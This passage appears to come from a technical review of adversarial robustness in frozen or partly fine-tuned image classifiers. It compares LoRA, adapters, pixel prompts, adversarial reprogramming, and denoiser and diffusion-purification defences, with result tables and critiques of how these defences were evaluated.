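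### What the argument does not cover

The collision and margin arguments both assume that $\varphi$ stays fixed, as it does in linear probing. A pixel prompt changes the input images but not the backbone's weights, so the prompted model's robustness probably still depends heavily on the backbone's. Prompt tokens, adapters, LoRA and sparse updates change $\varphi$ itself, so neither argument limits how robust the new function can become.

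Nern and colleagues state this restriction for their theorems, and their experiments support it. In those experiments, attacks moved the features of a robust ImageNet model by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Linear probing on Fashion-MNIST had 0% robust accuracy, but fine-tuning every weight raised it to 63.5%. The sensitivity of the original features predicted the results of linear probing but not those of full fine-tuning, so how much a small update can change has to be tested experimentally.

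### Six methods from a standard start

Hua and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They adversarially fine-tuned two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, training either the head alone or the head together with adapters, LoRA, the bias terms (the constants added within each layer), prompt tokens at every layer, or all the other weights. They tuned the learning rate for each method and tested the models with PGD-10 at 8/255.

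The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of ViT-B from three starting points: standard pretraining on ImageNet, CLIP, and adversarial pretraining on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

| Trained part | Standard, CIFAR-10 | Standard, Caltech | CLIP, CIFAR-10 | CLIP, Caltech | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 50.45 | 25.91 | 45.26 | 5.29 | 51.62 | 36.68 |
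| LoRA | 47.68 | 1.07 | 41.01 | 4.86 | 56.28 | 45.16 |
| Adapters | 29.13 | 10.94 | 28.51 | 6.60 | 52.63 | 46.51 |
| Prompt tokens | 31.40 | 9.89 | 24.87 | 4.86 | 54.25 | 46.79 |
| Bias terms | 31.19 | 16.07 | 32.06 | 4.95 | 52.94 | 47.19 |
| Head only | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 35.81 | 48.22 |

With standard ImageNet pretraining, full fine-tuning did best and linear probing stayed below 5%. On Caltech-256, every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20%, even with Swin-B, where the best of them, prompt tokens, reached 18.36%. LoRA came within three points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, much as in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, but failed completely on Caltech-256.

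CLIP's much larger training set did not help. With a trained head, its features gave 74.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% robust accuracy. Full fine-tuning from CLIP was also worse than from ImageNet on both datasets. CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its training objective as well as its data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data, but it does show that a large pretraining set can't replace adversarial pretraining.

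The frozen features cannot account for all of the lowest accuracies. A head that assigned every image to the same class would have 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, far more than the 0.21% in the table. On Caltech-256, LoRA's clean accuracy was 1.01%, while a model with a trained head and no LoRA update reached 53.80%. LoRA could have matched that model with an update of zero, so in this case the training failed.

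Ngnawé and colleagues found a likely reason for similar failures in full fine-tuning. If training uses full-strength attacks from the first step, the model may learn almost nothing about the new task for many epochs (passes through the training data). With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the delay was about 10 epochs on Caltech-256 and 25 on a dataset of car models. The researchers therefore start with clean images and gradually raise the limit to its target.

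At 4/255, this schedule improved a CLIP vision transformer on Caltech-256 from 31.91% clean and 15.49% robust accuracy to 74.83% and 46.64%. The poor CLIP results of Hua and colleagues may therefore be due in large part to the training schedule. The gain was smaller for a standard ViT at 8/255, where robust accuracy rose from 19.52% to 26.89%. On a dataset of dog breeds at 4/255, the schedule lowered the ViT's robust accuracy from 19.97% to 15.69%, while clean accuracy rose by 14 points. Ngnawé and colleagues trained all the weights in every experiment, so it is unclear how much the schedule would help LoRA or adapters.

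### The reversal with robust pretraining

The order of the methods changes with a robust backbone. Averaged over the two datasets, LoRA on ViT-B reached 50.72% robust accuracy and full fine-tuning 44.15%. Adapters, prompt tokens and bias terms also did better than full fine-tuning. On Swin-B the advantage nearly disappeared, with prompt tokens averaging 55.23%, full fine-tuning 54.13% and LoRA 53.57%. On Caltech-256, training the head alone gave the highest robust accuracy for both architectures.

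To see how much of this robustness came from pretraining, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the same robust models on clean images. With Swin-B on Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 47.10% when they trained only a new head, 11.50% when they trained prompt tokens, and 0.16% when they fine-tuned the full model. Adversarial training raised the head-only result by about seven points, to 54.47%. Full fine-tuning reached 49.13%, nearly all of it from adversarial training. Freezing the backbone therefore protects features that are already robust, although it is a handicap when the features are fragile.

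Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) had already found the same contrast in smaller networks. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, they retrained only the last layer on clean images of a new task. When they moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a standard backbone reached 83.05% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while a robust backbone reached 72.05% clean and 17.70% robust. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself had 45.84% robust accuracy under the same attack, so transfer lost more than half of that robustness. Separately, they reinitialised and retrained progressively more of a robust network on clean images of its original task. Retraining only the last blocks did not reduce robustness, but robustness dropped suddenly once they retrained earlier blocks too.

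A head trained on clean images may still rely on fragile features when robust ones are available. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining the head on clean images lowered robustness by more than it raised clean accuracy, in contrast to what Shafahi and colleagues found on the original task. The same could happen in the worked example, because clean training would favour the head that uses $s+t$.

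The difference between the two kinds of pretraining also has some theoretical support. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which each image combines a few hidden components. In this model, some networks that minimise the clean pretraining loss lead to a non-robust classifier on the new task. Under further assumptions, robustness from adversarial pretraining carries over to the new task even when the new head is trained on clean images.

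The robustness a model inherits from pretraining also has limits. Hua and colleagues trained every method with attacks at 8/255 on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget used in pretraining, a Swin-B model with only a new head had 73.5% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for adapters. At 8/255, the head-only model fell to 30.9%, below the 36.3% for adapters, so a new head could not extend the backbone's robustness as far as adapters could.

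### Robust linear initialisation

Adversarial fine-tuning usually begins with a random head. The first updates then depend on meaningless class scores and may damage robust features before the head has learned to use them. Robust linear initialisation, the method that Hua and colleagues propose, avoids this in two stages:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train only the head on adversarial examples.
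2. Start adversarial fine-tuning from that head, using LoRA, adapters, bias terms or all the weights.

LoRA and adapters initially leave the first-stage model unchanged if their matrices are set to zero. Zero initialization does not suit prompt tokens, because even tokens filled with zeros receive some of the attention and change the output.

The table gives average robust accuracy for Swin-B, in percent, over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, Stanford Dogs and a dataset of bird species. The PGD-10 tests used 8/255 throughout, while AutoAttack used 4/255 on the last three datasets, which explains why the AutoAttack averages are higher.

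| Trained part | PGD-10, random head | PGD-10, robust head | AutoAttack, random head | AutoAttack, robust head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 40.04 | 46.25 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 42.17 | 44.37 | 50.6 | 53.7 |
| Adapters | 42.43 | 43.34 | 51.1 | 52.4 |
| Bias terms | 43.74 | 44.20 | 52.5 | 53.5 |

On average across the four methods, the robust head raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and PGD-10 robust accuracy by 2.44 points. Full fine-tuning gained by far the most and moved from last place to first. Much of the apparent advantage of small updates on a robust backbone therefore came from the damage a randomly initialized head does to full fine-tuning.

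The averages combine very different results across datasets. On Stanford Dogs, the robust head raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning under PGD-10 from 24.79% to 45.57%, but training the head alone had already reached 45.45%, so the second stage added only 0.12 points. On CIFAR-10, where the pretrained features suited the task less well, full fine-tuning with the robust head reached 60.85%, compared with 37.30% for the head alone.

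The two stages take longer than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Training the first head on clean images instead takes less compute, but on Caltech-256 robust accuracy was 1.3 to 3.0 points lower than with the full method. Both variants rely on the backbone already being robust. With a standard backbone, the first stage would produce a head with almost no robust accuracy, so robust linear initialisation would offer little benefit.

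## Trained pixel prompts and input reprogramming

Pixel prompts leave all the network's weights unchanged, including the final layer's. On a backbone with standard pretraining, they have shown little robustness against an attacker who knows the prompt. On a robust backbone, a prompt can transfer some of the robustness to a new task, but clean accuracy is usually low.

### From an attack to a way of adapting models

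The technique began as a way to misuse other people's classifiers. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, place a small image from a new task in the centre of a large one and fill the surrounding frame with a trained pattern:

$$X_{\text{adv}}=\tilde X+\tanh(W\odot M)$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the small image padded to full size, and $W$ holds the trained values. The mask $M$ is 0 in the centre and 1 in the frame, and the tanh function keeps the pattern within the network's normal range of pixel values. A fixed label mapping assigns each class of the new task one of the network's original classes. In a task of counting white squares, for example, the ImageNet label "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. Training adjusts $W$ to make the mapped label more probable.

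With a trained pixel pattern added to the input, six ImageNet classifiers counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy. Other patterns gave 95% to 98% on handwritten digits and 59% to 69% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed near 97% when Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the digits' pixels, so the new images did not have to resemble photographs. Pretraining mattered much more, as five of the six networks stayed below 46% on digits when their weights were random. Adversarial training did not protect against this misuse. An adversarially trained Inception V3 reached 97.52% on digits, compared with 97.53% for the standard version.

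Bahng and colleagues used the same mechanism for ordinary transfer learning and called it visual prompting. They resize each new image to the network's full input size and add the pattern to it. Averaged over 12 datasets, a prompt raised CLIP's clean accuracy from 54.2% to 78.2%, compared with 83.1% for linear probing. With an ImageNet ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), the prompt reached 25.7%, compared with 72.5% for linear probing. The arbitrary label mapping may explain part of this gap. When they prompted ResNet-50 to separate cats from dogs, accuracy was 100% with matching labels and 62.5% with the two labels swapped.

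They also found that a single prompt helped more on datasets whose images look alike. A generator network can instead make a separate pixel prompt for each image, as it can with prompt tokens. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* also covers this variant.

### Why one pattern is weak against an attack

Let $\rho(u)$ be the largest budget at which the frozen classifier $f$ still labels every perturbed version of $u$ correctly. A prompted classifier receives $x+\delta+p$, so an attacker can reach the same box of images as before, now centred on $x+p$. If pixel values are not clipped, the largest budget the prompted model withstands at $x$ is exactly $\rho(x+p)$.

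The prompt can therefore shift an image but cannot make $f$ less sensitive at any input. Adversarial training of $p$ has to find a single shift that moves images of every class to inputs where the frozen model is already robust. A standard classifier with 0% robust accuracy is not robust at any test image, and if it is robust at other inputs, reaching them may require different shifts for different images.

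For a linear model, the prompt can't help at all against perturbations of the input, beyond moving the decision threshold:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta+p)+b=w\cdot(x+\delta)+(b+w\cdot p)$$

In a linear model, the prompt $p$ only changes the constant term, as Elsayed and colleagues point out for reprogramming in general. An attacker can therefore lower the score by as much as without the prompt. Any larger benefit has to come from the network's nonlinearity, which lets $p$ change how the network processes $x$.

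Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, provide a way to compare the prompt with the attack. They approximate the loss as linear in the pixels. If $g_i$ is the loss gradient for image $i$ and $g$ is the average of these gradients, the best prompt with a limit of $c$ per pixel value lowers the average loss by $c\|g\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. They measure how well the gradients agree by

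$$r=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|_1}\in[0,1]$$

Under the same approximation, an attack with budget $\varepsilon$ raises the average loss by $\varepsilon\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|_1$, because it can follow each image's own gradient. Since $r$ is at most 1, a prompt no larger than the attack can at best cancel it, and only if $r=1$. Real prompts are much larger than 8/255, which helps the defender, but the linear approximation is less reliable at that size.

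In fourteen reprogramming tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that success correlated with gradient agreement and the number of pixels in the pattern. Similarity between the tasks did not help. They reprogrammed an ImageNet network to read Arabic digits but failed to do the same with a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits.

### One prompt per class

In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) tested pixel prompts as a defence on a model's original task. They took a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and trained a universal prompt on the sum of the clean loss and the adversarial loss. They then tried a separate prompt for each of the ten classes. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

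| Prompt | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal, clean training | 94.48% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal, adversarial training | 27.75% | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| One per class, trained separately | 19.69% | 13.91% | 13.58% |
| One per class, trained jointly (C-AVP) | 57.57% | 34.75% | 33.63% |

The universal prompt cost 67 points of clean accuracy and ended up only seven points above a classifier that always gives the same answer.

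With one prompt per class, the system has to choose a prompt without knowing the image's class. Chen and colleagues run the network once with each prompt $p_i$ and select the class with the highest score under its own prompt:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i f_i(x+p_i)$$

Separately trained prompts do badly under this rule. Each $p_i$ is trained only on images of class $i$, so a pattern that makes the network predict $i for any image minimizes its training loss. Such a pattern works like a backdoor trigger, which forces a chosen prediction wherever it appears. At test time, all ten prompts produce high scores for their own classes, so the highest score reveals little about the image.

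Class-wise adversarial visual prompting, or C-AVP, trains the ten prompts together with three more losses. For an image of class $y$, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}\ell_1&=\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x+p_k)-f_y(x+p_y)\\ \ell_2&=f_i(x+p_i)-f_y(x+p_i)\quad\text{for } i\ne y\\ \ell_3&=\max_{k\ne y}f_y(x+p_k)-f_y(x+p_y)\end{aligned}$$

Lowering $\ell_1$ makes the selection rule choose the correct class. Lowering $\ell_2$ keeps a mismatched prompt from causing the model to predict that prompt's class, and lowering $\ell_3$ makes the correct class score highest when the matching prompt is present. Each loss has a minimum of −0.1, so training does not reward margins larger than 0.1.

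The second loss contributed most. Adding it alone to the separate training raised PGD-10 accuracy from 13.91% to 25.40%, while adding either of the others alone lowered accuracy slightly. Adding the first and second losses together raised it to 32.39%.

C-AVP adds little time at inference because its prompts are fixed after training. Chen and colleagues report that inference takes 1.4 times as long as with the plain network, compared with 59 to 518 times as long for three defences that optimise for each test image. Two of those three defences had higher robust accuracy than C-AVP, at 40.3% and 50.6%.

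It is unclear whether the attack on C-AVP included the prompts. Chen and colleagues define robust accuracy by adding the prompt to adversarial examples made "against the victim model", and their symbol for that model refers to the frozen network alone. The small difference between the PGD-10 and PGD-100 results does not show that the prompts were included, because if the attack targeted only the frozen network, more steps would not necessarily make it stronger against the network with prompts.

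### An attack that includes the prompts

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained C-AVP and their own method, PAP, with attacks computed through the prompts. They then tested both against the same kind of attack, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Backbone and prompts | Clean accuracy | 20 attack steps | 40 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
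| Standard, C-AVP | 77.74% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Standard, PAP | 90.44% | 27.95% | 17.64% |
| Robust, C-AVP | 83.08% | 45.32% | 45.08% |
| Robust, PAP | 84.70% | 47.94% | 47.04% |

C-AVP lost all its robustness on the standard backbone, scoring 0.01%. However, the retrained version differs from the original, since its clean accuracy is 20 points higher. Xu and colleagues also normally apply only the prompt for the network's predicted class, instead of trying all ten. The result is therefore strong evidence against C-AVP, but not a direct test of Chen and colleagues' system.

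With its own selection rule, C-AVP reached 52.17% clean accuracy and 32.26% accuracy under AutoAttack in Xu and colleagues' tests, close to the original results. But they list AutoAttack among their general attacks and treat an attacker who has the prompts as a separate, adaptive case. Their blurring experiment also suggests that they computed the general attacks on the frozen network alone. Blurring the images raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 25.92%. A fixed blur is differentiable, so an attack that included it would very probably have brought accuracy back to near zero.

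### Phase-and-amplitude prompting

PAP applies its prompts after a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and the phase is its position. Xu and colleagues associate amplitude with texture and phase with the structure of objects. PAP has one phase prompt $p_\phi$ and one amplitude prompt $p_\xi$ for each class, and turns an image with phase $\phi_x$ and amplitude $\xi_x$ into

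$$x^p=\mathcal F^{-1}(\phi_x+p_\phi,\;\xi_x+w\,p_\xi)$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ converts the waves back into pixels. Every five epochs, training multiplies the weight $w$ by the ratio of robust accuracy with only the amplitude prompt to robust accuracy with only the phase prompt. The loss covers clean and adversarial images, includes a penalty for changing the image too much, and has a term like C-AVP's second loss for mismatched prompts.

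At test time, the network first classifies the image without a prompt. PAP then applies the prompts for the predicted class, and the network classifies the prompted image. This takes two passes regardless of the number of classes, while C-AVP's rule would need 200 on Tiny-ImageNet, one for each class.

On both standard backbones, the learned value of $w$ was 0, so PAP used only the phase prompt. Adding a fixed angle to each wave's phase is a linear operation $U$ on the image that preserves the length of any vector if the output stays real-valued. An attacked image becomes $U(x+\delta)=Ux+U\delta$, so the prompt changes the perturbation's direction but not its length. This can disrupt a perturbation computed without $U$, but an attacker who knows the prompt can take $U$ into account.

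On a standard backbone, PAP's main results are 37.34% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.27% under C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. If C&W targets the frozen network alone, it stops just across that network's decision boundary, and almost any later change to the image can undo the error. The high C&W figure is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The query-based test was also lenient. Xu and colleagues limited Square Attack to 200 queries, compared with up to 5,000 in AutoAttack, and even the unprotected network kept 22.10% accuracy.

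The adaptive attack is much more informative, but accuracy under it probably still overstates robustness. Accuracy fell by ten points between 20 and 40 steps, so the attack had not converged. The attack also assumes that PAP always applies the prompt for the true class. In the deployed system, an attacker can change the network's first prediction and make PAP apply the wrong prompt. A stronger attack would try each wrong class in turn, search for a perturbation that makes PAP select that class's prompt, and check whether the final prediction is also wrong. Since a standard network is easy to fool, 17.64% is an upper bound, and the true robust accuracy could be considerably lower.

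On the robust backbone, PAP had 47.04% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. The same kind of backbone without prompts had 44.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is usually stronger than PGD. Most of the robustness therefore came from the backbone, and the prompts may have added very little.

### Prompts on a robust backbone

Work on reprogramming models for new tasks long focused on clean accuracy. In *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note that earlier methods had not considered adversarial robustness.

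Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, tested whether a prompt inherits robustness from its source model. They trained prompts on clean images for new tasks, using one standard and three adversarially trained ImageNet models. The prompted standard model was not robust, while the prompted robust models kept a substantial share of their correct predictions under attack. Prompts for robust models also contained recognisable shapes and textures, whereas those for the standard model looked like noise.

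Li and colleagues used the one-step FGSM attack, which was enough to show that the standard model failed, but PGD or AutoAttack might lower the results for the robust models. They also calculated adversarial accuracy only over images that the model classified correctly without an attack. On CIFAR-100, one prompted ResNet-18 had an adversarial accuracy of 75.07% but a clean accuracy of 3.53%. Multiplying the two gives an overall robust accuracy of 2.65%, compared with 1% for guessing.

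Robust models often had low clean accuracy. On a German traffic sign dataset, a prompted ResNet-50 reached 53.94% clean accuracy with standard pretraining and 17.64% with robust pretraining. Both results used iterative label mapping, which reassigns the labels during training based on the model's predictions.

Li and colleagues' remedy, prompt boundary loosening, makes the label mapping less strict. It divides the 1,000 ImageNet scores into groups and keeps only the highest in each. With groups of ten, for example, 100 scores remain, and the method maps each class of the new task to one of them. The network stays frozen, and the prompt has to move an image towards any of ten ImageNet classes instead of one particular class.

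Li and colleagues compared this method with adversarial training of the prompt. For a robust ResNet-50, the table shows overall robust accuracy under FGSM, calculated by multiplying their clean and adversarial accuracies.

| Dataset | Clean training | Adversarial training | Loosening | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 6.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Textures | 7.9% | 9.1% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| Pets | 10.5% | 9.2% | 12.9% | 12.0% |

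Loosening helped on all three datasets with almost no extra computation, mainly by raising clean accuracy. Adversarial training took about six times as long and lowered overall robust accuracy in three of the six comparisons. Even the best result was below 13%. If the defender can replace the final layer, training a new head on the robust backbone is probably better, since this worked well for Hua and colleagues on Caltech-256.

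### Changing how a frozen network matches features

Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, use the word "reprogramming" for a change inside the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its $D$ inputs $x_d$ by weights $a_d$ and adds the products. The sum is $D$ times their mean, which is also the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(a_dx_d-\frac zD\Big)^2$$

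Replacing the squares with absolute values makes the solution $D$ times the median. The weights stay the same, but a few extreme products now have much less influence.

Suppose five products are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The ordinary sum and the median rule both give 5. If an attacker changes the last product to −3.8, the sum falls to 0, while the median rule gives 4.5. If the attacker instead lowers every product by 0.3, both rules give 3.5. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel slightly, so it is more like the second case, and Hou and colleagues' method is indeed weaker against such attacks.

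The method mixes the two rules using a weight $\lambda$, and can be used with no training, by training only $\lambda$, or by training the whole network. Hou and colleagues report that training only $\lambda$ on a frozen ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy from 41.46% to 44.09% at 8/255. This is a small gain over a model that earlier adversarial training had already made robust. In several of their experiments, the method also scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, the reverse of the usual order, so the gain needs to be confirmed with an attack designed for the median-like computation.

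## Denoisers placed in front of a frozen classifier

A pixel prompt only shifts the set of images an attacker can present to the frozen network. A denoiser can shrink this set because its correction depends on the input. If a denoiser $g$ restored the original image from every allowed perturbed version, no allowed perturbation would change the classifier's output.

No real denoiser achieves this. For example, a filter that averages each pixel with its neighbours nearly cancels a perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next, but it leaves a perturbation of +8 across a whole region unchanged. An attacker who knows about the filter will choose a perturbation that survives it. A stronger denoiser lets fewer perturbations through, but it also removes details that the classifier needs.

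### A denoiser trained on the classifier's outputs

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) puts a trained convolutional denoiser in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier. The first version minimised the pixel difference between the denoised image and the clean one, but it raised accuracy on images attacked with a budget of 4/255 only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The noise left after denoising was small in the pixels but grew through the classifier's layers, and near the output it was almost as large as without the denoiser.

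Their second version compares what the frozen classifier $f$ computes from the two images:

$$L=\|f_l(g(x+\delta))-f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of a late layer. With the class scores as $f_l$, accuracy was 75.2% at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with 76.2% on clean images. The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so the denoiser was partly adding a helpful perturbation. A closely related version won a 2017 competition with 107 teams.

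Liao and colleagues computed their attacks without the denoiser, and they concede in a footnote that such attacks are properly called "oblivious". In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy at 4/255 to 0%. The attack needed no special technique because the denoiser is differentiable and deterministic.

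### Denoised smoothing

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, give the denoiser an easier task. It has to remove random noise that the defender adds, and no longer a perturbation that an attacker has designed. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
2. Denoise every copy.
3. Classify every denoised copy with the frozen classifier.
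4. Return the most common class.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are randomised smoothing, an earlier technique that works with any classifier and comes with a proof of robustness. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length) below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

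can change the majority class. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Moving the image by a distance $r$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most $r/\sigma$, and $R$ is the distance at which the two could meet. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R\approx0.64$ for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

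Nobody can compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from many noisy copies of the image and uses cautious bounds. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certificate at least that large. Apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack within that radius, while accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound.

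An ordinary classifier has small certificates because it handles Gaussian noise badly. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, first to reduce pixel error and then to make the frozen classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. When they treated the ResNet-50 as a black box and trained the denoiser on other classifiers instead, certified accuracy was 31%. A classifier trained entirely on noisy images reached 52%, so keeping the classifier frozen lowered certified accuracy by 19 points.

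### An off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one for denoised smoothing without training anything. They choose the model's timestep $t$ so that its noise level matches $\sigma$:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

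Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original image remains at step $t$. The method multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step. Image generation normally takes hundreds of smaller steps, but each adds fresh noise, and the model then tends to invent details that belong to another class. A deterministic sampler with several steps avoided this problem and gave higher accuracy than the single estimate, but it required 35 evaluations of the diffusion model per copy.

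The table gives the results on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the best of three noise levels for each radius.

| L2 radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% was 14 points above the best earlier result by any method. But a deployed system has to use one noise level. With $\sigma=1.0$, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is only 50.0%. With $\sigma=0.25$, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is zero, because certifying that radius requires a $p_A$ too close to 1 to establish with 10,000 copies.

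The improvement over Salman and colleagues also reflects a better classifier, which had 88.6% accuracy before smoothing. To test how much freezing the classifier limits certified accuracy, Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10 images. At a radius of 0.5, fine-tuning raised the certified accuracy of a convolutional classifier from 55.7% to 63.8%, but that of a vision transformer pretrained on more data only from 63.0% to 65.5%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses the mismatch between denoised and clean images. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the approach to CLIP, adapting the denoiser with a few synthetic images instead of real training data.

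### Why these certificates do not cover a budget of 8/255

An L2 radius limits the total length of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel value. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 8/255\approx12.2$, about 24 times the radius at which Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% accuracy.

An L2 certificate of 0.5 covers a change of 0.33/255 to every value at once. The radius of 3.0, with 13.1% certified accuracy, covers slightly less than 2/255. But an L2 perturbation of length 0.5 can also change a single value by half its full range, which the per-pixel budget forbids. L2 and per-pixel figures therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

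### Purification without a certificate

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which also adds noise and removes it with a pretrained diffusion model. DiffPure runs the many-step denoising process once and classifies the result, so it uses no vote and provides no certificate, but it targets the larger per-pixel perturbation budgets. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise increases. However, their bound on the distance between the purified and the clean image also grows with the noise, so the defender needs an intermediate amount.

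DiffPure's reported accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% with a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best model of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure reached 40.93%.

These figures depend on how well the attack computes gradients through the purifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every denoising step. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process and used them to attack the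 full one. The table combines the two papers' results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. All the PGD attacks average gradients over random runs.

| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA | Replaced by the identity | 81.40% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Direct, shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD | Direct, shortened process | 46.84% |

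BPDA was the weakest attack here, although many earlier papers on purification treated it as the strongest. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA assumes the purifier leaves an image almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images. With direct gradients, AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD, though it is usually stronger.

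Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP, which guides the denoising so that the output stays close to the input, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. DISCO, a denoiser that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed the remaining approximation by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which gives full gradients in limited memory. With 200 attack steps and 20 random runs per step, they measured 45.83% for DiffPure, compared with 71.29% in the original evaluation and 51.13% in Lee and Kim's. Doubling either the steps or the runs changed the result by less than half a percentage point.

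Lee and Kim also found that purification can make an already robust classifier less accurate under attack, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement under AutoAttack. Under the stronger PGD attack, one adversarially trained classifier had 69.03% accuracy alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with moderate noise, and 52.97% with more noise. The purifier probably makes images less like those on which the classifier learned to be robust.

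### Randomness and repeated attempts

Nie and colleagues saw randomness as a source of robustness. In their tests, a deterministic version of the denoising process had 39.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, 31 points below the random version. Under the stronger attack of Li and colleagues, a similar deterministic sampler had 41.21% accuracy, fewer than five points below the random sampler. The comparison is rough because the samplers differ, but it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of randomness came from attacks that handled it badly.

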